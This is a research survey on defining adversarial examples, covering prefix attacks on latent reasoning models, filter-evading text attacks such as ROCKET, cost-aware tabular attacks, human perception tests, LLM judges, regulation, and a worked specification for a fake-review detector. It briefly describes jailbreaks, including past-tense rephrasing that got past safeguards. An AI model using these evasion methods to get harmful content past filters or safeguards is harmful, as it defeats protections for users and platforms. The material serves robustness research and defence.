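Some recent models, called latent reasoning models, save computation by carrying their intermediate steps as a few lists of numbers instead of writing them out. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short prefix could mislead these models. For each problem and each model, they used the model's gradients to search for five tokens that would make a wrong answer more likely when placed before the question. The table shows results on 300 GSM8K problems. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct in a milder test, where the prefix was an ordinary fact such as "A bicycle has 2 wheels".

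| Model | Reasoning | No prefix | Five chosen tokens | Correct answers kept after a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 3.9% | 64% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.7% | 25.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 61.4% | 86% |

CODI is built on Llama-3.2-1B and CoLaR on the DeepSeek model, so these are fairly close comparisons. Numbers in the prefixes caused much of the drop in accuracy. They appeared in 70% of the prefixes found for CODI but in under 1% of those for Llama. With three-token prefixes, CODI's accuracy fell to 7.8%, but only to 26% when the search excluded numbers.

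The five stray tokens are easy to see in the prompt, and the change appears to be label-preserving. A separate language model checked each prefix and flagged none of the five-token ones as able to change the correct answer.

The results for chosen tokens describe a worst case, since the attacker needs access to the model's internals and a new search for each problem. The difference between the two kinds of model may also be partly due to how the attack works. A model that writes out its steps produces a lot of text between the prefix and the answer, which probably makes a token's effect on the answer harder to predict.

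The test with ordinary facts is closer to normal use, but whether a fact is irrelevant still depends on the problem. One of the 30 facts was that April has 30 days. If it came before the question about a man's earnings in April, a reader would have good reason not to treat the month as exactly four weeks.

### Poor reasoning, odd sentences or harder problems?

Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret failures on altered problems as a lack of genuine reasoning. The cases where models gave the old answer after the numbers changed support this view, as does o3's trouble with counting. Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from GSM8K problems and found that models still gave the expected answer in 20% to 40% of cases. They take this as a sign of memorisation, but it is weaker evidence, because a person who reads that someone bought a house, repaired it and raised its value could also guess that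 the question is about profit.

Some wrong answers may come from a reasonable reading of an odd sentence. Suppose Natalia's problem adds that five of the clips she sold in May were bent. School problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a reader might assume that the bent clips were returned and subtract them. A model that subtracts them has misinterpreted what the examiner wanted, but its arithmetic may be correct. This could explain errors caused by details about the clips, but not errors caused by mentioning bicycle wheels or by switching between "$5" and "5 dollars".

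The altered problem may also simply be harder, for example because it has larger numbers, extra percentages or text that needs decoding. For logical formulas, Geisler and colleagues could check this by running conventional solvers on the altered versions. Word problems could be checked by giving both versions to people, but none of these studies reports a human control group. Golikov and colleagues call their changes trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rules, but did not test this on anyone. In GSM-SEM, reviewers judged whether the variants were sound, but the paper does not report the reviewers' accuracy or solving times. Claims that people would find the altered problems just as easy therefore rest on the researchers' own judgement.

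Most of this research tests small or older models, and stronger models usually lose much less. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points when only the story changed, and GPT-5.4 lost 3% on scrambled text. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, which is no longer among the latest. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested it on general and scientific questions instead of school arithmetic. The study added about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, which no reader could mistake for relevant information.

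They measured the average change in accuracy and also what happened to each question. If Δᵢ is the change in the model's chance of answering question i correctly, then over N questions

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

If one question gains 20 points and another loses 20, the average change is 0 but the instability is 20. A third measure is the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Answers to the same question vary even without added text, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this random variation and subtracted it from the last two measures. The table gives their results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

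| Model | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

All four models answered without a reasoning phase. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning partly reduced the instability. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the four, but its average was near zero because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

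For this kind of added text, at least, the failures depend on the model rather than the problem. If the text made certain questions harder in themselves, different models should tend to fail on the same ones. But in their MMLU-Pro data, the average correlation between models' changes was 0.00, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones.

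## Does an attack have to be unnoticeable at all?

Many real attacks are easy to notice. Spammers misspell the words that filters look for, and people who illegally stream films crop the picture or record a television screen. They don't mind if people notice the changes, as long as the message arrives or the film is watchable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines which real attackers need a change that nobody can see. It defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't limit the size of a change or require the attacker to start from an existing input.

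### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
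| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" could not find a real product or service whose attackers needed an indistinguishable change. Attackers often benefit from a less visible change, because they can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can still try a visible one.

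They also examined the threats that other researchers cite to justify norm bounds. One is a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Anyone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Another is a number plate that traffic cameras misread. People can review the photographs, so a driver would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to both cameras and people.

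Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and their failure to find a case in 2018 doesn't prove that none exists. But their experiment on handwritten digits shows the risk of assuming the wrong constraint. They took the best available defence for MNIST, a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and changed only the background pixels that weren't close to the digit. The digits stayed readable despite the obvious changes, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could also fool it by drawing a random line across the image, which took a median of six attempts.

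An attacker may not need to change anything. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 1% to 5%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 100 to about 20.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. In Goodfellow's view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily attackers can find and repeat them. If a defence loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points under attack, it is worthwhile when attacks make up more than this share of all inputs:

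a / (a + b)

For one defence in the paper, the threshold was 7.1%, counting only attackers who keep to the assumed norm bound.

### Judging text attacks by the attacker's goal

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied similar reasoning to text. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still have people understand the insult. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small edits and good grammar, although they accept that natural-sounding text makes spam and fake news more effective. They also object that most researchers test attacks on tasks with little relevance to security, such as classifying film reviews.

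Their benchmark, Advbench, has ten datasets for five tasks: detecting misinformation, fake reviews, abusive language, spam and sensitive information. Their attack, ROCKET, imitates tricks that people use on social media. It adds distracting words at the start or end of a text, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters until the filter makes a mistake. It uses only the filter's decision, which is all an ordinary user can see. The table compares ROCKET with earlier attacks on BERT under the same condition. The last two columns show people's ratings, from 0 to 2, of how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning.

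| Attack | Success, abusive tweets | Success, Amazon reviews | Success, SpamAssassin emails | Meaning kept, abusive texts | Meaning kept, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 18.8% | 0.3% | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 43.0% | 2.2% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| PSO | 66.9% | 23.8% | 0.9% | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1.03 | 2.00 |
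| ROCKET | 72.4% | 38.7% | 1.1% | 1.98 | 1.78 |

BERT-Attack and PSO often got abusive tweets past the filter but usually lost the insult, which defeats the attacker's purpose. ROCKET almost always kept the insult. A defence that looks for replaced words restored 85% of the tweets altered by TextFooler, but only 13% of those altered by ROCKET.

Some attacks also looked much weaker under realistic conditions. On Enron, the second spam dataset, no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of emails. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the attacker's limited access and partly to distinctive features of these tasks, on which BERT was already very accurate.

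ROCKET itself ignores the standard 280-character limit that real attackers faced on Twitter at the time. It added 180 copies of the word "peace" to each abusive text, which changed the average tweet by 1,083 characters. The results are therefore better evidence about the filter than about what someone could have posted on Twitter. A platform could also delete long repetitions before classifying a text, a defence that the paper doesn't test. The repetition reduced the tweets' perplexity by 98%. Perplexity is a language model's measure of how unpredictable a text is, and it is a common test of fluency, so the altered tweets scored as more fluent than the originals.

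### Changes an attacker can make, afford and profit from

A definition can start from the attacker's means and motives instead of limiting how much an input changes. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for tabular data, where each input is a row of different kinds of facts, such as a person's income, age and type of phone. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone costs money, though nobody can say whether it is a "small" change. Raising the payment to $2,000 is a large change, but it could bring the fraudster much more money.

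Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning input x into x′, and g(x′) the attacker's gain if x′ gets past the model. Kireev and colleagues first restrict the attacker to inputs that are feasible, meaning that the attacker can actually produce them. They then propose two definitions. In the first, a budget in money replaces the norm bound:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

In the second, the attack must earn at least a margin τ:

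g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

The defender only needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher ones.

A spammer can use any email that still carries the advertisement and a working link. Suppose a million emails cost $20 to send, and every thousand that reach a reader bring in $3. If the filter lets 1% through, 10,000 emails arrive and earn $30, for a profit of $10. Misspelling the suspicious words gets 4% through but puts off half the customers. The 40,000 emails earn $60, for a profit of $40. Readers notice the misspellings, but this matters to the spammer only because it loses sales.

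A seller of fake reviews works on a graph that joins users to the products they have reviewed. The seller can add edges from accounts under their control but can't delete a genuine customer's review, whereas a simple edge budget counts both as one change. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures such attacks by the extra revenue they bring to a product. If a fake review costs $5 and adds $20 in sales when it stays up, and a detector removes a share p of them, the profit per review is

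20(1 − p) − 5

This falls to zero at p = 0.75, so a detector could miss a quarter of the fake reviews and would still make the business pointless. Changes the reviews make to the graph's degrees or homophily matter only if the detector uses those properties.

A loan applicant can write anything on a form, but some entries are fixed or easy to check. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) treats race and sex as immutable in records of criminal defendants, and checks whether altered medical data stay within feasible ranges. DeepFool, one of the attacks it tested, changed immutable features. Three others didn't, but only because they couldn't change categorical features at all. Entries must also be consistent with each other. For example, a loan's monthly instalment must match its amount and length. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), only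 one earlier line of work on attacks for tabular data took such relationships into account.

Ballet and colleagues consider an applicant whose form a bank's expert may check. They assume that the expert looks hardest at the most important entries. If rᵢ is the change to feature i and vᵢ is the feature's importance, they measure how noticeable the whole change is by the norm of

(v₁r₁, v₂r₂, …, vₙrₙ)

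A false income therefore counts for far more than a false number of pets. Their attack misled the model in 86% of cases on one credit dataset and in about 95% on the other three. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in the ordinary L-2 norm, but smaller in the weighted one. However, they estimated importance from each feature's correlation with the outcome, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* points out that nobody had tested this definition or its rivals on people.

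Kireev and colleagues suggest treating detection as an expected loss. Suppose the loan is worth $2,000 to the applicant and getting caught costs $3,000. If the bank catches a false income 60% of the time, lying about it brings an average loss of $1,000:

0.4 × 2,000 − 0.6 × 3,000 = −1,000

If the bank catches false answers to minor questions only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives a gain of $1,750. Being noticed is then one cost among several. But estimating how often the bank notices still requires working out what observers can detect.

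In experiments on about 600,000 financial transactions, Kireev and colleagues estimated that a successful attack made an average profit of $10 to $125, depending on the model. The estimates assume prices for changing the card type, email domain and device. The definition used in training also affected how well the defence worked. On home-loan data, training against attacks with a fixed budget did little to stop attackers who sought a profit, and in one case it increased their profit. Training against attacks limited by a profit margin helped against both fixed-budget and profit-seeking attackers.

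A simpler defence, removing the features an attacker can change, is sometimes enough. In detecting automated Twitter accounts, removing every feature an attacker could buy, such as likes, reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. But on the home-loan data, removing every feature that applicants could change reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%.

### Why the correct label still matters

Kireev and colleagues deliberately don't require an alteration to preserve the true label. They argue that any feasible, affordable attack that achieves its goal is a threat. This works for fraud, because using a different phone doesn't make a fraudulent payment honest. It works less well for loans, because an applicant who pays off a credit card to qualify counts as an attacker under this definition, but may also have become more likely to repay the loan. If so, the bank has made no error. Without a condition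 on the label, the definition can't separate applicants who mislead the model from those who improve their finances.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by making preserved meaning a top priority. By success rate alone, BERT-Attack would look better than ROCKET on Amazon reviews, but it usually destroyed the attacker's message. They argue that the change doesn't have to be hidden, but they still require something close to label preservation.

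An attack has to be unnoticeable only if the correct output depends on the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast image classification, where it does, with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. A model that gives instructions for making explosives has failed whatever the prompt was, so the attacker may write anything. Without any limits, however, an attack can succeed without revealing a meaningful weakness, for example by including harmful text in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

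### When someone checks the input

Some researchers still consider concealment essential. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states that attacks must be imperceptible to people. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that invalid words are unlikely to defeat a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot them. It accepts visible errors only when the aim is to make models more robust. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* cites work with a major bank to argue that concealment matters wherever staff check the inputs.

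Visible changes can be a risk for the attacker, since readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected most of the altered texts. But a loan officer sees only one version of an application, and people who inspect poisoned data usually don't have the original either. In these cases, the attacker needs an input that looks genuine, but it doesn't have to be indistinguishable from a particular original. Even the bank example therefore falls under "non-suspicious input" in the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues.

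### Protecting a system or testing a model

Small changes are also worth studying when no attacker exists, because a model that changes its answer after a harmless edit has made a mistake, whoever made the edit. A search for the worst case can find mistakes that a random sample of test inputs would miss. Gilmer and colleagues accept this use and object only to presenting the results as improvements in security. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, later gave evidence that errors under attack and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause.

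The two sides therefore have different purposes. Researchers who reject the requirement want to protect a system in use. For them, the perturbation set should contain what real attackers would do, which depends on prices, platform rules and human checks. Researchers who study small changes without an attacker want to know whether a model has learned its task. They need inputs whose correct answers they know, so an invisible change is a fair test even if no attacker would bother to make it.

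*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the security view to programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. It considers gradient-based attacks impractical because real attackers can't see such a program's gradients and usually can't query it. It regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more realistic. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that researchers have called realistic and finds that some would not have achieved the attacker's goals, so the same standard rules those out too.

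Rando and colleagues accept both purposes and ask researchers to say which one they are pursuing. For security, they think demonstrating an attack is useful even without a precise definition of harm, if the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems such as norm bounds, and call robustness within such a bound necessary but not sufficient. This robustness is necessary only if every change within the bound keeps the correct label, but with a budget of 0.4, some changes to MNIST digits change the correct label.

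In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also favour narrow tests for language models. One of their examples is a model trained to withhold a secret key, where a program can easily check whether an attack has extracted the key. They acknowledge that such tests may miss real dangers. People discovered that putting a forbidden request in the past tense was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading models of the time, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed.

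## How could a definition be shown to be the right one?

A definition of "unnoticeable" compares an altered input with the original, or with normal data, and produces a result such as a distance or simply "allowed" or "not allowed". To check the definition, researchers need an independent measurement of the property it stands for. For undetectable changes, they must find out what observers notice, and for label-preserving changes, whether the correct answer has changed. A definition is too loose if it allows changes that lack the property, and too tight if it excludes changes that have it.

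### When do people start to notice a change?

Psychophysicists study how physical stimuli relate to perception. They measure the just noticeable difference, the smallest change an average observer detects. Sen, Zhu and colleagues applied this idea to adversarial images in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. They first surveyed 32 papers, of which 27 used L-p norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

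Their experiment tests a distance without choosing a budget. The researchers take an image x₀ and add a pattern v at increasing strength until a person notices, at strength aᵥ. They then repeat this with other patterns. If a distance d matches human perception, all the just-noticeable images are equally far from the original. The condition number compares the two extremes:

condition number = largest d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) / smallest d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀), over all patterns v

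A perfect measure scores 1. Testing only some patterns can make a measure look better than it is, but not worse.

Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, with ten patterns for each. Eight patterns shifted some of the image's colour values by equal amounts, affecting anywhere from one value to all 268,203. The other two came from standard attacks. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the pattern and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change to catch people who weren't paying attention, and 42 of the 68 participants passed all four. The table gives condition numbers based on the median person who noticed each change.

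| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L-3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Wasserstein distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| L-2 between neural network features | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The largest numbers come partly from comparing patterns that change one colour value with patterns that change hundreds of thousands. But the L-2 distance at which people noticed a pattern also varied between less extreme patterns. On the macaw image, people noticed one attack's pattern at a distance of about 1,049, but they noticed an equal shift of every colour value only at 4,402.

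A single budget can therefore be too loose for one attack and too tight for another. The usual L-infinity budget is 8 out of 255. People noticed one attack's pattern on the panda from 4 upwards, so this budget allows visible changes. On the cat, they didn't notice changes to a small rectangle of pixels until 35, so the budget excludes most of the changes they missed, including those from 20 upwards that made the network mistake the cat for a lynx.

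Sen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only three images and that participants could always look at the original again, which a real inspector often can't do. Each participant also decided how different an image had to look to count as altered. Asking people to pick the altered image from a pair would reduce this variation.

Researchers can't strengthen a text edit smoothly, but they could adapt the method by showing readers versions of a text with one, two, three or more edits of the same kind. Suppose half the readers notice the changes once there are two typing errors, but it takes six synonym swaps for half to notice. A simple count of edits then has a condition number of 3. A second group could label the same texts, which would show how many edits it takes to change the label.

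### Do people agree with each other?

Human judgements are a poor standard if people disagree about them. The share of cases on which two annotators agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one annotator says that 94 of 100 altered texts keep their meaning, and another says that all 100 do. They agree on 94%, but kappa is 0, because the second annotator could have given the same answers without reading the texts.

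*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests how typing errors, spacing, paraphrases and similar changes affect language models' scores on standard benchmarks. It counts a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest kinds of edit: typing errors, deleted common words, merged words and split words. They agreed on 89.2% of samples, with a kappa of 0.714. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 samples of the same kinds and found five faults, a preservation rate of 99.8%.

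The experts' answers suggest that faults were more common than GPT-5 reported, which was in 0.2% of samples. Two people can disagree about a sample only if at least one of them sees a fault. If the 89.2% is an average over pairs of experts, they disagreed on 10.8% of samples, so each expert must have reported faults in at least 5.4% on average. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotations on 94.0% of samples, but a judge that approved everything could score about the same.

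The most damaging word-level edit lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. If about 5% of the altered questions no longer have the original answer, a substantial part of that drop may come from the changed answers rather than from model errors.

### Do similarity scores match human judgement?

An automatic score can validly replace human judgement only if the two rise and fall together. Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder was broadly consistent with people's ratings of three attacks. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was less reliable because it gave one attack high scores even though people considered its paraphrases poor.

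Ranking attacks of very different quality is easier than separating good examples from bad ones, and more recent results are less encouraging. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), neither the encoder nor ParaScore, a newer measure of paraphrase quality, correlated strongly with human annotations of film-review sentences. The automatic scores usually favoured the attack that changed the original text least, which suggests they partly measured how much of the wording was kept.

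The gap between automatic measures and human judgment was wider in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). The attack did well on automatic measures, but people judged that only 7% of the altered texts they checked kept their meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. According to the paper, the causes may have been substitutes from a masked language model (as in BAE and CLARE) and deleted words that broke the grammar. Nearly all the texts checked came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, which may have required heavier changes than usual.

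Scores can also differ between texts that people rate the same. When Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite invented stories, the rewrites aimed at a classifier had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for those aimed at people, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Yet human raters found that both kinds followed equally well from a summary of the events. This doesn't prove the score wrong, because the raters judged how well the stories fit the summary, while the score measures similarity to the original. But it shows why researchers should first state which judgement a score is supposed to replace.

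### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model whether an altered text keeps its meaning or label. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack on text classifiers, has GPT-4o label the altered texts and reports how many still match the original label. This check can accept an invalid attack if an edit changes the correct label but GPT-4o still gives the original one. It can also reject a valid attack if a harmless edit causes both GPT-4o and the classifier to give the wrong label, which hides a weakness that the two models share.

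Shared blind spots are especially likely when one model has several roles. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and judged them alongside human annotators, while GPT-5 judged the word-level edits and was also one of the models under test. A model that misses a detail when it rewrites a question may miss it again when it checks the result.

*perturber* (2026), a tool for altering texts, uses a separate, stronger model as the judge, which compared 313 pairs of texts three times each. The paper also reports edit distance, because a judge's approval means little if the two texts are nearly identical. These checks exposed two defects in the tool, which its developers then fixed. A separate judge is an improvement, but language models may still share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

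Small edits can also mislead an LLM judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example where a minimal change to a text raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests four judges on text with spelling and punctuation errors. Its rules leave content words in place, and it assumes that the original labels still apply without checking every altered text. A test of judges can therefore depend on an unchecked definition of a harmless change.

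*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others at least as well as that person does, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators.

A judge that does well on ordinary texts can still fail on attacks, as the grammar checker in TFAdjusted did. Suppose a judge approves 10,000 altered texts, but the correct label has changed in 200 of them. A good classifier gives all 200 their new label, and the researchers wrongly count each one as a successful attack. If the classifier also errs on 3% of the other 9,800, there are 294 real successes. About 40% of the 494 reported successes are then invalid, although 98% of the judge's approvals were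 correct. People should therefore check a sample of the successful attacks, not just a sample of all altered texts.

### What NIST and EU law require

Official documents don't settle which changes an attacker may make. In the glossary of their 2025 report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition sets no limit on the size or visibility of the change. Elsewhere, they write that changes to text must preserve its meaning and that attacks in cybersecurity must satisfy the application's constraints, but they don't prescribe a measure for either. Their list of the most common types of data doesn't include graphs. The report is voluntary guidance, and it recommends testing defences with adaptive attacks.

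The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their protections must, where appropriate, cover inputs designed to make a model err. The article names adversarial examples but specifies no perturbation set, distance or budget. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the development of those benchmarks and measurements.

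CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard to support the article, defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition gives no measure of "small" and compares the input with "a typical or expected input" instead of a particular original, which suits inspectors who never see an original. The text may still change. Its public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to a catalogue entry from the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

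The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Annex III does not list the detection of fake reviews, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the detector in the next example.

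### A worked specification for a fake-review detector

Suppose a shopping site has a detector that reads the text of each review and a graph linking users to the products they reviewed. A seller pays for favourable reviews and wants the detector to accept them. The specification covers only evasion. The prices and limits below are illustrative.

The observer is a site moderator who sees the review, the account's history and other reviews of the product. The moderator has no original to compare the review with, and can only judge whether it looks genuine. The specification allows an attack if moderators flag its reviews at most 10 percentage points more often than genuine ones. Suppose they flag 15% of 400 fake reviews and 10% of 400 genuine ones. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.6, so even the upper end, about 9.6, is within the limit. With only 100 reviews of each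 kind, the margin would be about 9 points and the result would be inconclusive.

The review must remain fake, meaning that the reviewer was paid to write it or had not used the product. It must also recommend the product, because otherwise the seller gains nothing.

The attacker may post any text about any product from accounts the seller controls, but can't edit or delete other people's reviews. If the seller wants 25 reviews and each brings in $20, the budget is $500, because spending more would lose money. For example, 25 established accounts at $10 each and 25 reviews at $5 each cost $375. The remaining $125 pays for 25 reviews of unrelated products, which make the accounts look more normal.

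Readers can't tell from a text whether its author was paid, so the researchers commission the fake reviews themselves, on a closed copy of the site, and collect genuine ones from confirmed buyers. A paid review stays fake however it is reworded, so its label is certain. To check for over-robustness, they also ask buyers to express their real opinions in the style of the fake reviews. A detector that flags these too has learned to reject the style rather than fake reviews. Some errors are unavoidable, because a detector that uses only a review's text and its position in the graph can't classify both a paid review and a genuine one correctly if they match in both respects.

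Five people read each review without knowing its origin, and at least four must say that it recommends the product. A language model can screen the reviews first if it differs from the detector and has passed a test against human annotators. People then check a random sample of the reviews that got past the detector.

The adaptive attackers are a separate team that knows the detector, the price list and every automatic check. They look for reviews that pass the checks but break the conditions, such as sarcastic praise that the language model treats as sincere. They might also create accounts that each have a normal number of reviews, all posted on the same night. In earlier experiments, attackers who knew which graph statistic a defender used could largely evade it, so the team must be free to change the graph as well as the text. New readers and moderators then judge the results.

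A second team looks for practical attacks that the specification excludes, starting with fake reviews uncovered by tip-offs or undercover purchases. Real attackers may use simpler methods than researchers expect. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

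| Condition | Too loose if | Too tight if |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five readers see a recommendation | New readers reject over 5% of the successful attacks that passed the check | Reviews that fail the check still raise sales |
| Moderators flag fake reviews at most 10 points more often than genuine ones | New moderators find a gap clearly above 10 points | Real campaigns with a larger gap routinely stay online |
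| The attacker uses only controlled accounts and spends at most $500 | Testers can't carry out the permitted attacks at the listed prices | Over 5% of known real campaigns used other means or profitably spent more |

If a condition turns out to be too loose or too tight, the researchers can adjust its limit. If it is too loose for some kinds of edit and too tight for others, as the L-infinity budget was for the panda and the cat, no single limit will work and they need a different measure. A robustness certificate could cover only the part of the specification that a program can check, such as all the ways to add a few links from known accounts while the text stays fixed.
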